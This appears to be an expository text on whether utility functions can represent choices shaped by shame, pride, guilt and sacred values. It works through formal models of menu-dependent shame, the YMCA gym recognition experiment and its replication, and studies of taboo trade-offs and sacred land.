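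Menu-dependence need not involve pride or shame. In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Sen attributes the switch to what the diner learns from the menu. Frog's legs suggest that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak, so the diner thinks better of the cook, though his taste in food has not changed.

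It can be hard to tell whether a choice changed because of shame or because of new information. People in dictator games are less willing to give money when they can also take some from the other person. Someone who gives a dollar in the ordinary game, but neither gives nor takes once taking is possible, has reversed her ranking of two options that were available both times. Giving nothing may look less mean when she could have taken money. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, consider another possibility, that the option to take signals something about who is entitled to the money. This doubt applies less to the private version of the $9 exit, because the options were the same in both versions and only the recipient's knowledge differed.

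### A theorem about shame

If shame makes the value of an option depend on the menu, we can still ask how a person ranks the menus. In *Ashamed to be selfish*, Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012) study a person who first picks a menu of ways to divide money and then picks a division from it. The recipient sees only the second choice. The student with the $9 offer is in nearly this position. She chooses between exiting, which is a menu with one item, and playing the game, which is a menu with eleven.

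The theorem starts from conditions on how she ranks menus. In words, and leaving out technicalities, the main ones are:

- **Order.** Her ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous.
- **No gain from worse company.** If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding B's options to A never improves A. Someone who feels no shame would find the combined menu exactly as good as A. Someone who does may find it worse.
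- **A consistent norm.** If she prefers a menu containing only *a* to a menu containing *a* and *b*, then *b* must make her ashamed of choosing *a*, so she considers *b* more admirable. These judgments must fit together into a ranking of all divisions from most to least admirable.

If she meets the conditions, a utility function represents her choices between menus. The value of a menu is the highest number she can get from any option *a* on it by this formula:

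u(a) − shame(a, b*)

Here u is her private ranking of the divisions, the one she would have if nobody were watching, and b* is the division on the menu that she herself finds most admirable. Shame is zero if she chooses b* and positive if she chooses something less admirable.

An observer can infer her private ranking from her choices between one-item menus, because she has no better option to be ashamed of rejecting. When adding an option makes a menu worse for her, that reveals her norm, and how much worse the menu gets shows how much shame she feels. Under further conditions, Dillenberger and Sadowski show that the most admirable division is the one that John Nash's classic theory of bargaining recommends, where the product of the two people's gains is largest. If both value every dollar equally, an even split of $10 has a product of 25, while a nine-to-one split has a product of 9.

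To see why someone would exit under this formula, suppose a woman privately cares only about her own money. When an even split is available, she feels 6 units of shame if she keeps all $10, and each dollar she gives reduces that shame by 1.2 units.

1. If she keeps everything, she gets 10 − 6 = 4.
2. If she gives $1, she gets 9 − 4.8 = 4.2.
3. If she gives $5, she gets 5 − 0 = 5, which is the best she can do in the game.
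4. If she takes the exit, she gets 9, because that menu contains nothing more admirable.

She would give away half her money if she had to play, and would leave for anything over $5. Someone half as sensitive to shame would keep the $10, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7, and so would also prefer to leave with $9. This fits the three students who had planned to give nothing and left anyway. A utility function that covers menus can represent both people's choices consistently, though they look inconsistent if the function covers only dollars.

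Dana and colleagues suggest a similar formula, adapted from work by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg on tipping taxi drivers. Their cost depends on the gap between what a person gives and what she thinks the recipient expects. It yields the same numbers in this example if she thinks the recipient expects $5. But if she learned that the recipient expected nothing, this cost would disappear even with an even split still available, whereas in Dillenberger and Sadowski's model it would remain as long as her norm did. Neither formula can fully explain the students' choices if people otherwise care only about their own money, because 13 of the 24 students in the private version gave something although no one expected it.

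### Adding pride and temptation

Besides shame, later models include pride in behaving well and temptation to behave badly as reasons to care about what is on a menu. For example, a person might compare menus that contain "keep" (keeping $10), "split" (dividing it evenly), or both.

| Feeling | Preference between menus that reveals it |
|---|---|
| None | A menu with both is exactly as good as the better of the two options alone |
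| Shame | She prefers "keep" alone to a menu with both |
| Pride | She prefers a menu with both to "split" alone, although she would split either way |
| Temptation | She prefers "split" alone to a menu with both |

The ashamed person wants the generous option removed, the tempted person wants the selfish one removed, and the proud person wants the selfish option available so that she can turn it down. A researcher who sees only that all three split the money cannot tell them apart.

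The models differ mainly in the reference point, the option a person compares her choice with. According to Hashidate's *Social Image Concern and Reference Point Formation* (2018), Dillenberger and Sadowski use the option the person finds most admirable. Özgür Evren and Stefania Minardi (2017) use the most selfish one, so that a person can enjoy having been more generous than she had to be. Kota Saito (2015) uses both, which allows for pride and shame together with temptation. Hashidate's own model includes these as special cases and lets the reference point change from menu to menu, and even be a division that is not on the menu. Hashidate points out that people may feel tempted whether or not anyone is watching, whereas pride and shame in these models depend on how others see the choice. If temptation had driven the students to exit, they should still have exited in the private version.

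In *Norms and Emotions*, Saruya and Yagasaki (2025) base the reference point on what a person thinks others *do*. Their pride-shame representation uses a private utility u, a measure w of how admirable she thinks each option is, and the option r that she considers typical. If her choice x is less admirable than r, she feels shame, and her utility is u(x) − [w(r) − w(x)]. If x is more admirable, she feels pride, and her utility is u(x) + β[w(x) − w(r)], where β is the weight of pride relative to shame.

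Suppose a charity collector is on the way to a woman's house. Privately, donating is worth 0 to her and not donating is worth 4. Donating has an admirability of 6, not donating has 0, and β is one half.

- If she thinks her neighbours don't donate, refusing is worth 4 and donating is worth half of 6, or 3. She refuses.
- If she thinks they do donate, refusing is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and donating is worth 0. She donates, but would rather have been out, which is worth 4.
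- If she thinks they don't donate but comes to see donating as more admirable, at 10 instead of 6, donating is worth 5. She donates, and is glad the collector came.

In the last two cases the woman makes the same donation from the same menu, and only her willingness to open the door shows whether she gave out of shame or pride. Saruya and Yagasaki warn that someone who looks at the donation alone may wrongly conclude that the opportunity to donate made her better off. They also use the model to explain an experiment by David Klinowski. Learning that others had donated a lot led people to give more if they had already agreed to take part, but made them less likely to take part if they had not yet decided.

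Saruya and Yagasaki's model differs from Dillenberger and Sadowski's on whether an admirable option that nobody takes can cause shame. Suppose the woman thinks giving $100 would be admirable but is sure that none of her neighbours would do it. She can refuse without shame in Saruya and Yagasaki's model, whereas in Dillenberger and Sadowski's, having the option to give $100 makes refusing more shameful. Hashidate leans towards the second view for some people, who may feel ashamed of selfishness even where everyone accepts it, because they have absorbed the maxim that selfishness is bad. Which model is right probably varies from person to person. The $9 exit can't show which one applies, because an even split is both admirable and fairly common.

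### "$10 after being seen to refuse"

A defender of utility functions can say that the students never contradicted themselves. They turned down "$10 after being seen to refuse" and took "$9 with nobody asking". These are different outcomes, so a utility function may give them different numbers, such as 4 and 9. Likewise, the woman at dinner does not change her mind about apples if "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts. In *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, Isaac (1997) defends utility functions extended in this way, arguing that someone with moral motives may appear inconsistent because an observer has described her options badly.

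But we can make a utility function fit any choices by redescribing the outcomes. If a person makes one choice from each menu, we can describe every outcome as "option x, chosen from menu A", then assign 1 to the outcomes she chose and 0 to the rest. Each described outcome belongs to only one menu, so no two choices can conflict. The function fits them all, but it can't be used to predict what she will choose from a new menu. Isaac accepts this, writing that without specific claims about motives, utility maximization is a "theory" without empirical content, and that if economists may freely add new sources of utility, they can explain any behaviour after the fact.

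The reply has to be that only some redescriptions are legitimate. One reasonable test is Isaac's requirement that different observers be able to agree on what the options are, if necessary by using observable stand-ins for moral considerations. The exit experiments pass this test because the experimenter decides what is on the menu and what the recipient will learn, and can record both without guessing at anyone's feelings. The experimenter can also let people choose between the redescribed outcomes, so "$9 with nobody asking" is an option a student can accept or refuse, not just a phrase that rescues the theory. Similarly, Pattanaik and Xu's (2019) framework for criticisms of classical rational choice theory allows criteria that depend on the menu, and treats the question of which options count as distinguishable as part of the theory.

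The conditions on menus rule out some choices. Suppose a woman prefers a menu with only "keep" to a menu with both options, and also prefers a menu with only "split" to the menu with both. By the rule for finding her norm, each option would have to be more admirable than the other. No function of Dillenberger and Sadowski's form can therefore represent her, whatever private ranking and degree of shame one gives her. Nor can such a function represent the proud person who wants the selfish option on the menu so that she can refuse it, because in their model adding a less admirable option that she would not choose doesn't change how much she values the menu.

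So the charge of triviality is wrong for a model of shame alone, but it becomes somewhat stronger as models add feelings. Choices that fail the test for shame may pass one for shame and pride. If they fail that too, a theorist can add temptation or allow a reference point that is not on the menu. Each addition may be realistic, but it leaves fewer choices that would count as evidence against the model.

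Experiments could test these models more severely than they have so far. Each student in the exit experiments chose once between the game and the $9. That is enough to refute a utility function that depends only on dollars, but not to check whether a student's choices between many menus are consistent. That check would require the same person to rank several overlapping menus, as people rank budgets in a test of GARP. In an earlier version of their paper, Saruya and Yagasaki (2024) suggest basing such a test on the conditions, and Hashidate suggests collecting people's answers anonymously.

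Anonymity matters because all these models assume that choosing a menu causes no shame. In the exit experiments, the recipient never learned who had left, but the experimenter did. The students also knew what they had done, and people can be ashamed in their own eyes. Two-thirds of them stayed in the game when staying meant that the recipient would learn about the game. Some may have been generous and some indifferent to what a stranger thought, but others may have wanted the $9 and found sneaking out more shameful than staying. For those students, "$9 with nobody asking" would again be the wrong description.

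## Measuring pride and shame in dollars at a gym

A theorist can give shame any strength that makes a model work, such as 6 units for keeping $10 instead of sharing it. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) instead measured pride and shame in dollars, by asking people what they would pay to have others learn how they had behaved, or to keep others from learning it. If these prices also predict what people do, pride and shame trade off against money much as other goods do, and one utility function can include them all.

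### What members would pay to be on a list

In June 2017, two YMCA branches in North Carolina invited their 15,382 members to join a month-long program. For each day a member came to the gym, an anonymous donor would give the branch $2. Some participants would also get public recognition. At the end of the month, everyone in this recognition group, and no one else, would receive an email listing each person's name, number of visits and donations. Of the 428 members who joined, Butera and colleagues randomly assigned 193 to the recognition group and 192 to a comparison group.

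Before the month began, each member was asked about eleven levels of attendance, from no visits to 23 or more. For each level, she said whether she would want to be on the list if she came that often, and how much of an $8 reward she would give up to get that choice. Her answers gave a dollar value for recognition at each level, from −$8 if she would give up the full reward to stay off the list to $8 if she would give it up to be on the list.

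For the remaining 43 members, these answers had real consequences. Half the time, the member got her wish and kept the $8. Otherwise, a computer drew a random price between $0 and $8. If she had offered more than that price, she paid it and got her wish. If she had offered less, she kept the $8 and got the opposite of her wish.

Under these rules, she does best by offering what staying off the list is worth to her. Suppose that is $3. If she offers $5 and the computer draws $4, she pays $4 for something worth $3. If she offers $1 and the computer draws $2, she misses the chance to pay $2 for it.

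Asking about each attendance level separately also avoids errors from the common tendency to overestimate how often one will go to the gym. Members in the recognition group had expected to come about 13 times but came about 8. A single question about whether they wanted to be on the list would have measured the pride they expected to feel as regular gym-goers.

Members without recognition came about seven times, and recognition added about 1.2 visits, or 17 percent. That estimate is statistically significant only after controlling for members' past attendance. Ninety-three percent of members would pay to get on or off the list at one or more levels of attendance. The average amount members would pay to be on the list was negative for few visits and rose with each higher level. It ranged from about −$2 to $2 across all answers, and from about −$4 to $4 across levels close to what each member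 expected, perhaps because people think less carefully about attendance they find implausible.

A few members, 31 in all, seemed to want to look average instead. For them, the price peaked at about seven visits and then fell steeply.

### The curve from visits to dollars

Butera and colleagues call the dollar value of being on the list an image payoff. Using the answers about plausible levels, and allowing for the fact that nobody could offer more than $8, they estimated a curve that comes to roughly this:

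image payoff = 0.64 × (visits − 5.8) − 0.02 × (visits − 5.8)²

The standard is 5.8 visits, the point at which shame turns into pride. By this formula, being on the list costs a member who never comes $4.38, but is worth $2.34 to someone who comes 10 times and $4.83 to someone who comes 18 times. The second term makes the curve concave, so the first visit of the month improves the payoff by 85 cents and the eighteenth by 17 cents.

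The standard is 1.85 times the average attendance of all members, but this estimate is imprecise, and members may have compared themselves with the average instead.

Whether recognition makes people better or worse off in total depends on the shape of the curve and the height of the standard. Suppose a gym has two members, one who comes once and one who comes nine times, so the average is five visits.

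| Standard | Value of each visit | Member with 1 visit | Member with 9 visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 cents throughout | −$2 | +$2 | $0 |
| 5 | 75 cents below the standard, 25 cents above | −$3 | +$1 | −$2 |
| 7 | 50 cents throughout | −$3 | +$1 | −$2 |

In the second row, shame hurts more than an equal amount of pride pleases. In the third, people are equally sensitive to both, but the standard is so high that the average member falls short. If the curve is concave and the standard is at or above the average, the total cannot be positive.

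Gains and losses in the recognition group roughly balanced. The quarter of members who came least, averaging less than one visit, clearly lost, while the top two quarters gained. But people who joined the program had been coming almost twice as often as ordinary members. If the branches put everyone on the list, many more people would fall below the standard. The standard would also rise because recognition makes people come more often, so four visits, which look good when the average is 3.5, would look bad if it rose to 4.5.

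Allowing for both effects, Butera and colleagues predict that listing every member would add 1.75 visits per person, at a net loss of $3.41 each. The prediction depends heavily on the model. The loss falls to $1.18 if members care about what their attendance reveals about their character, rather than about the attendance itself. The loss becomes a gain of 70 cents if the standard is 0.58 times the average, as they found among strangers online.

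In their appendix, Butera and colleagues compare recognition with a cash scheme in which a branch raises its membership fee and uses the extra income to reward visits. If the rewards rose along the same curve as the image payoff, members would have the same incentive to come and would visit just as often. Fees and rewards would cancel out across the membership, whereas the losses from shame exceed the gains from pride, so each member would be $3.41 better off than under recognition. This argument works only if a dollar's worth of pride motivates people just as a dollar does.

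### Testing the exchange rate

Any eleven prices define a utility function, so no set of answers to the YMCA survey could have shown that a member lacked one. A harder test is whether people who price recognition at a certain amount also respond to it as they would to that much money. Butera and colleagues ran this test in April 2020 with an online task in which people raised money for the Red Cross by pressing two keys alternately. Each pair of presses scored a point, and every ten points raised 2 cents for participants from an online panel and 5 cents for students.

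Everyone did three rounds of up to five minutes each, in random order. Two were anonymous, and in one of those, participants earned as much for themselves as for the Red Cross. In the third round, others in the experiment might see each participant's photo, score and rank, along with the names of those who were students. Before the rounds, participants put a dollar value on recognition for each of 18 bands of scores, as the YMCA members had done for visits.

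Recognition raised scores by 13 or 14 percent in each group. In the online panel, recognition added 105 points, and its average price rose by 0.93 cents for every ten points scored. If esteem and money are interchangeable, a payment of 2 cents for every ten points should add 105 × 2/0.93, or about 226 points, but it added 186. The same calculation gives 216 points for students at Berkeley, where payment added 178, and 150 points for students at Boston University, where payment added 118. The predictions are too high by between a fifth and a little over a quarter, which is fairly close for a method that infers the effect of money from the price of recognition.

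The groups differed much more in where shame ended and pride began.

| Group | People | Average score in the public round | Score at which the payoff turns positive, roughly | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel | 968 | 912 | 540 | Positive |
| Berkeley students | 384 | 1,124 | 980 | About zero |
| Boston University classmates | 118 | 924 | 1,480 | Negative |

People in the online panel, who were almost certainly strangers, could score well below average and still be glad to have others see it. The Boston students took the same statistics course, and even the top quarter did not gain from recognition on average. Butera and colleagues suggest that shame is more common among people who know each other. The groups also differed in age and pay, so their explanation is only a plausible guess. The size of the audience made no detectable difference. A utility function fitted to the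 online panel would predict the wrong feelings for the classmates unless it accounted for who was watching.

### Fries's replication

Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the Red Cross experiments. He reproduced all the published results and found two small coding errors, neither of which overturned a conclusion. One mixed up the order in which some people did the rounds. The other made the online panel's curve look straighter than it was. Its slope falls by about 39 percent, rather than the published 25 percent, when the score rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

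The corrections slightly weaken the test of the exchange rate. In the original analysis, the gap between the predicted and actual effects of payment could have been due to chance in every group. In Fries's corrected estimates for the online panel, the model predicts that payment adds 239 points, but it actually added 182, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 3 to 123 points. Recognition may move people somewhat more than money of the same stated value.

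Fries also estimated a separate curve for each person. Some people valued only high scores, which he compares to a "winner takes all" attitude. Others minded only very low scores, as if they didn't want to come last. Some gave the same price whatever their score. The smooth average curve therefore describes the group, but may match few of the individuals in it. As with giving, each person needs a separate utility function.

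Some of the variety is probably noise. Fries tried a stricter rule that excluded anyone whose price changed direction more than once as the score rose. This removed 164 people from the online panel instead of 42, and recognition still affected scores.

### Shame in proportion to disapproval

All these prices are forecasts, because people named them before anyone knew how they would do. Butera and colleagues cite the work of the psychologist Daniel Sznycer to argue that such forecasts are reliable. Sznycer and his colleagues believe that shame evolved to stop people from doing things when the loss of others' esteem would outweigh the gain. To do that, shame would have to be stronger when more esteem was at stake.

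They tested this in 2016 in the United States, India and Israel. Some participants rated how badly they would think of a person in each of 29 discreditable situations, and others rated how ashamed they would be in that person's place. The situations that lowered people's opinion most also caused the most shame. Sadness and anxiety did not follow the audience's opinion in this way. In 2017 they did the same for pride, with 25 admirable acts and traits and 2,085 people in 16 countries. The average correlation between pride and an audience's esteem was 0.82 for local audiences and 0.75 for foreign ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Adam Cohen, Rie Chun and Sznycer repeated both studies in 2020 with the same result.

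These findings suggest that pride and shame come in degrees, as they must for people to weigh them against other gains. But the studies compared shame with disapproval and never with money. A woman could rate the shame of missing the gym at 2 and the shame of betraying a friend at 7, matching her neighbours' disapproval exactly, and still refuse any sum of money to betray the friend.

### Elster's pill

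Jon Elster argued in a 1998 article on emotions and economics that feelings such as guilt and shame are more than costs. Suppose guilt is all that stops a man from stealing a book. If guilt were only a cost, like a fine, he should be willing to buy a cheap pill that prevents it and then take the book. Elster thinks anyone whom guilt can stop would refuse the pill, because they would see taking it for that purpose as being as bad as stealing.

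The YMCA members who offered money to stay off the list did something a little like buying Elster's pill. The shame of poor attendance does seem to have been a cost they would pay to avoid. But the comparison is imperfect, because the email affected only what others knew, while the pill would stop the man from judging himself.

A defender of utility functions can represent the man's refusal by giving a low number to "stealing after taking the pill". Because the pill has removed the bad feeling, that number has to stand for his judgment that stealing is wrong, or that it would make him a thief, which is closer to Charles Taylor's view of shame. A researcher who measured only what the man would pay to avoid feeling guilty would miss that judgment.

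Elster also argued that emotions affect how people choose as well as what they stand to gain or lose. A woman who feels intense shame may want only to disappear, give enormous weight to the next five minutes, and believe that everyone is staring at her. Her ranking of the options can differ from the one she had an hour earlier, and a single function fits both only if the outcomes include her state of mind. The YMCA prices don't measure the size of this effect, because members named them calmly, at least a month before the email was due. The effect is probably small for a list of gym visits, but someone facing public disgrace could badly misjudge in advance what she would give to escape it.

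### When choosing causes the feeling

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that if choosing itself makes people feel guilty or proud, their choices don't show what would be best for them. They name the gym study, which Taubinsky co-wrote, among those affected by this problem. In their example, adapted from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, a woman called Norma divides money with a friend. She would love to have it all, but can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing.

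As in the earlier example of shame, $10 is worth 10 to Norma, an even split is worth 5, and guilt lowers her utility by 6 if she takes everything when she could have shared.

1. If she divides the money herself, keeping it all is worth only 4, so she splits it.
2. If someone else gives her the $10 without asking her, that is worth 10, the best outcome of all.
3. If she may hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her the $10, she is still responsible. Handing it over is worth 4, so she refuses and splits the money.

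In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model of menu-dependent shame, a person feels no shame when she picks the menu, so she can reveal her selfish wish by leaving. Norma never reveals hers, because in both situations where she has a choice, she acts like someone who sincerely prefers equal shares.

Norma's utility function, U(menu, choice), predicts what she does, but many other functions predict it equally well. Adding any number W(menu) that depends only on the menu changes the utility of every option on a given menu by the same amount, so her choices from that menu stay the same. But W can make one menu look better or worse for her than another. Her choices between menus don't show which function is right, because choosing a menu may bring its own guilt. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, however many stages of choice one adds, the data fit any private ranking of the outcomes unless one assumes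 that the earliest choice causes no feelings, an assumption the data cannot test.

Their solution combines choices with reported feelings, in three steps.

1. People choose between options and rate how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option gives them.
2. A statistical model finds the weights on these seven ratings that best predict the choices.
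3. People rate their feelings about outcomes they did not choose, and the researchers use the same weights to value those outcomes.

Bernheim and colleagues tried this online with 2,740 people. In one part, participants chose between a fairer and a less fair division, such as $2 each versus $4 for themselves and nothing for a partner. In another, a computer assigned the divisions. In the first draft of their paper, they report that moving guilt from its lowest to its highest rating made people 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option, even if happiness and satisfaction stayed the same. So people were not simply choosing whatever they expected to make them happiest. Pride had no clear effect of its own, and seems to have mattered mainly by making people happier or more satisfied.

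People were better off when the computer chose a division than when they chose the same one themselves. In the first draft, the difference averaged $1.03 for the less fair divisions and 37 cents for the fairer ones. Although people were prouder of a fair division when they had chosen it themselves, they were less happy and less satisfied with it. Choosing hurt more when the division was unfair, so people's choices made them seem to care more about fairness than they did when someone else imposed the division.

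Prices for avoiding a choice were misleading too. Sharing and exiting each became less attractive when the other was available. Bernheim and colleagues conclude in their 2025 revision that exit payments usually understate how much people benefit from a chance to share.

The gym prices may have a similar flaw. A member might think it cowardly to pay to hide her poor attendance, or vain to pay for applause, and so offer less than being on or off the list is worth to her. Butera and colleagues reduced this risk by deciding at random whether nine in ten members would be listed, so no one reading the email could tell who had asked to be on it. But a member would still know what she had offered, and might offer less for that reason.

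The combined method also has a weakness, which is its assumption that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. Robert Nozick objected that many people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but false experiences. Someone who wants her friend to be safe, and not merely to feel sure that he is, has a preference that no rating of her feelings can capture. The method does produce a single utility function that includes both guilt and money, and weights estimated from the exit games also predicted choices in the ordinary games well. But it does so by leaving out the kind of concern that people with sacred values say they have.

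### From gym visits to disgrace

Someone who would pay $4 to stay off a list can compare a small embarrassment with a small sum of money. In the Red Cross experiments, such prices also roughly predicted how hard people would work. Together, these results are good evidence against the idea that pride and shame are always too different from money for anyone to trade one for the other.

These results are weaker evidence that the trade is smooth for each person. Even if every YMCA member had a sharp threshold, with one feeling disgraced below three visits and another below eight, the average over hundreds of members would still rise gradually. The formula Butera and colleagues fitted also has no jumps, whatever the data look like.

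The $8 limit also meant that a member who would pay $9 to stay off the list gave the same answer as one who would pay anything she owned. This hardly matters in the YMCA study, because few people would ruin themselves over a list of gym visits. But if the email had named members who had betrayed a friend, the limit would have hidden the difference between a high price and a refusal to name one. Nothing the members did rules out such a refusal, since a person can sell her privacy about exercise for $4 and still refuse to sell her loyalty for any amount.

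## Offering money for sacred land

Someone who would not betray a friend for any sum can ignore offers of money, but people who hold a piece of land sacred sometimes oppose giving it up more fiercely once money is part of the deal. A utility function can represent a flat refusal to sell, as in the promise-keeper's formula. It is harder to see how one could represent people for whom extra money makes a deal worse.

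Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) reported this reaction in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. In the West Bank and Gaza, they surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

### One peace deal in three versions

Every participant opposed compromise on the issue in question, but some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. Ginges and colleagues call these participants moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up any of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes in Israel. Around 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists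 about the right of return.

Participants read a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions, chosen at random. The basic version asked their side for a painful compromise. The sweetened version added a material benefit. The symbolic version instead had the other side give up something that it held sacred. Each survey contained two such experiments, and these are the deals from one experiment in each:

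| Group | Basic deal | Sweetener | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return and get a state in the West Bank and Gaza | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
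| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem and get a state | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Among settlers and students who opposed compromise without holding the issue sacred, those who read the sweetened deal were less angry than those who read the basic one, and less inclined to support violence against it. Among the absolutists, the sweetener increased both anger and support for violence, even in experiments where it offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash.

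The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, and of joy at news of a suicide attack among the refugees. Among the settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter, although the effect on their average support was statistically borderline. The concessions had little practical value. Under the settlers' basic deal, for example, Israel would already take in no refugees. The concessions also didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

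### When money makes a deal worse

A utility function can fit these reactions if it assigns values to combinations of land and payment. For example, a settler might assign 100 to keeping the land, 102 to keeping it and receiving a grant, 10 to giving it up for nothing, and 5 to giving it up for the same grant. His ranking is complete and transitive, even though the grant makes keeping the land better and giving it up worse. Similarly, someone can like mustard on sausages and hate it on ice cream.

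The assumption that money always makes an outcome better fails here. The tests of giving relied on that assumption, and so does any formula that adds a value for land to a value for money. The repair is to redescribe the outcomes to include whether the deal involves a payment, which is a fairly modest change because anyone can see whether it does. It is harder to tell when a payment counts as a price. If the United States had begun paying the same billion dollars a year for unrelated reasons, the settler might have welcomed it. A researcher would have to find out how he understood the payment before predicting his reaction.

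The experiments also show less about individual rankings than they seem to. Each participant saw only one version of a deal, so nobody ranked the basic deal above the sweetened one. Participants reported feelings about imaginary treaties, and a person can still vote for the treaty that makes them angrier. Support for violent opposition is closer to a preference, but it is also only a survey answer.

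The same researchers later extended the finding, though their work does not amount to an independent check. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran reported that material offers could also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, including over values that had no religious content at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a 2021 study of Israelis, tested warnings of losses instead of offers of gains. The warnings had only partial success, but a concrete threat to democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 paper, still predicts that attempts to buy off devoted fighters will backfire, but allows that cost-benefit calculation may also play a large part in such conflicts.

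### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has an explanation for why an offer of money can offend. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods. This definition leads to three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, as when someone sells a vote. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's.

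In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups to judge five routine deals and nine taboo ones, including the sale of body organs, votes and adoption rights. On a seven-point index of outrage, the taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by any of the deals, while socialists objected even to some routine ones. What counts as sacred therefore depends on the community, and a utility function fitted to libertarians would be a poor predictor of their classmates' choices.

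Another experiment had 228 people judge Robert, a hospital administrator. In the tragic version, he has one liver for two dying boys, five-year-old Johnny and a six-year-old. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million to save Johnny or use the money for equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. Some participants read that Robert decided easily and quickly, and others that he found the decision very hard and thought about it for a long time.

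| Version | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: Johnny or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse when he was choosing between a boy and money. Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when he quickly spent the million on Johnny. The average for saving Johnny, across quick and slow decisions, was 2.45, so people thought considerably worse of him if he had hesitated first, even though the boy lived and the hospital spent the money either way. These are judgments of Robert, so they don't show that anyone's own preferences were inconsistent. But they give a person in his position a good reason to save the boy without deliberating, if he would be ashamed to have others know that he had weighed the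 boy against the money.

Participants also tried to reaffirm their values after contact with a taboo trade-off, which Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing. Those who read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale), and they were most willing when Robert had thought for a long time. In the campus experiment, mainstream liberals and conservatives were more eager to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the list of taboo deals. Tetlock and colleagues think merely considering such deals may make people feel dirty, but they acknowledge that the stories may simply have made the problems seem more urgent.

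All this makes it hard to find out what a person's utility function is, even if she has one. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a money value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive. A questionnaire whose only options are "prefer A", "prefer B" and "indifferent" cannot record that reaction.

### Rules about what one may do

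Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that people say they will not trade off, especially for money. In *Protected Values* (1997), they propose that such values come from absolute rules about actions rather than from the importance of the results. On this account, someone who thinks it wrong to destroy forests will also say it is wrong to buy shares in a logging company, even if another buyer would take them at the same price and her refusal would save no trees. She will tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. She will also be angry at the suggestion of a trade-off, and may persuade herself that nobody ever needs to make one.

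A utility function that counts only surviving trees cannot represent the woman who refuses the shares, because the same trees survive whether or not she buys the shares. A function can represent her if the outcome includes her own part in the destruction. Lim and Baron found the same features of protected values among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, although the three groups protected different things.

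Some of these features depend on how researchers ask. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, by Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin, compared two methods of measuring preferences and found that people with protected values seemed indifferent to quantity under only one of them. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Carmen Tanner and Medin found that protected values about the environment more often went with a duty to act than with a ban on acting, contrary to earlier studies. A duty to protect a forest is harder to satisfy than a ban on cutting it down, because one could always do more.

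### Selling a belief for up to $100

People can call a value sacred without giving anything up, so Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered participants real money. Forty-three adults chose between 62 pairs of statements, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and its Coke counterpart to statements about believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent person. They then learned that they could offer each answer for sale at a price from $1 to $100 or keep it out of the sale. For each answer on offer, a participant rolled dice to get a number up to 100, and if it was higher than her price, she sold the answer for that many dollars. At the end she had to sign a list of her statements, including the opposite of every answer she had sold.

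Participants offered to sell an average of 59 percent of their answers, and most either asked $1 or refused to sell. When Berns and colleagues asked again 6 to 14 months later, people gave the same answer on 96 percent of the items they had refused to sell. They said they had decided 73 percent of those items by right and wrong, compared with 28 percent of the items they had offered for sale.

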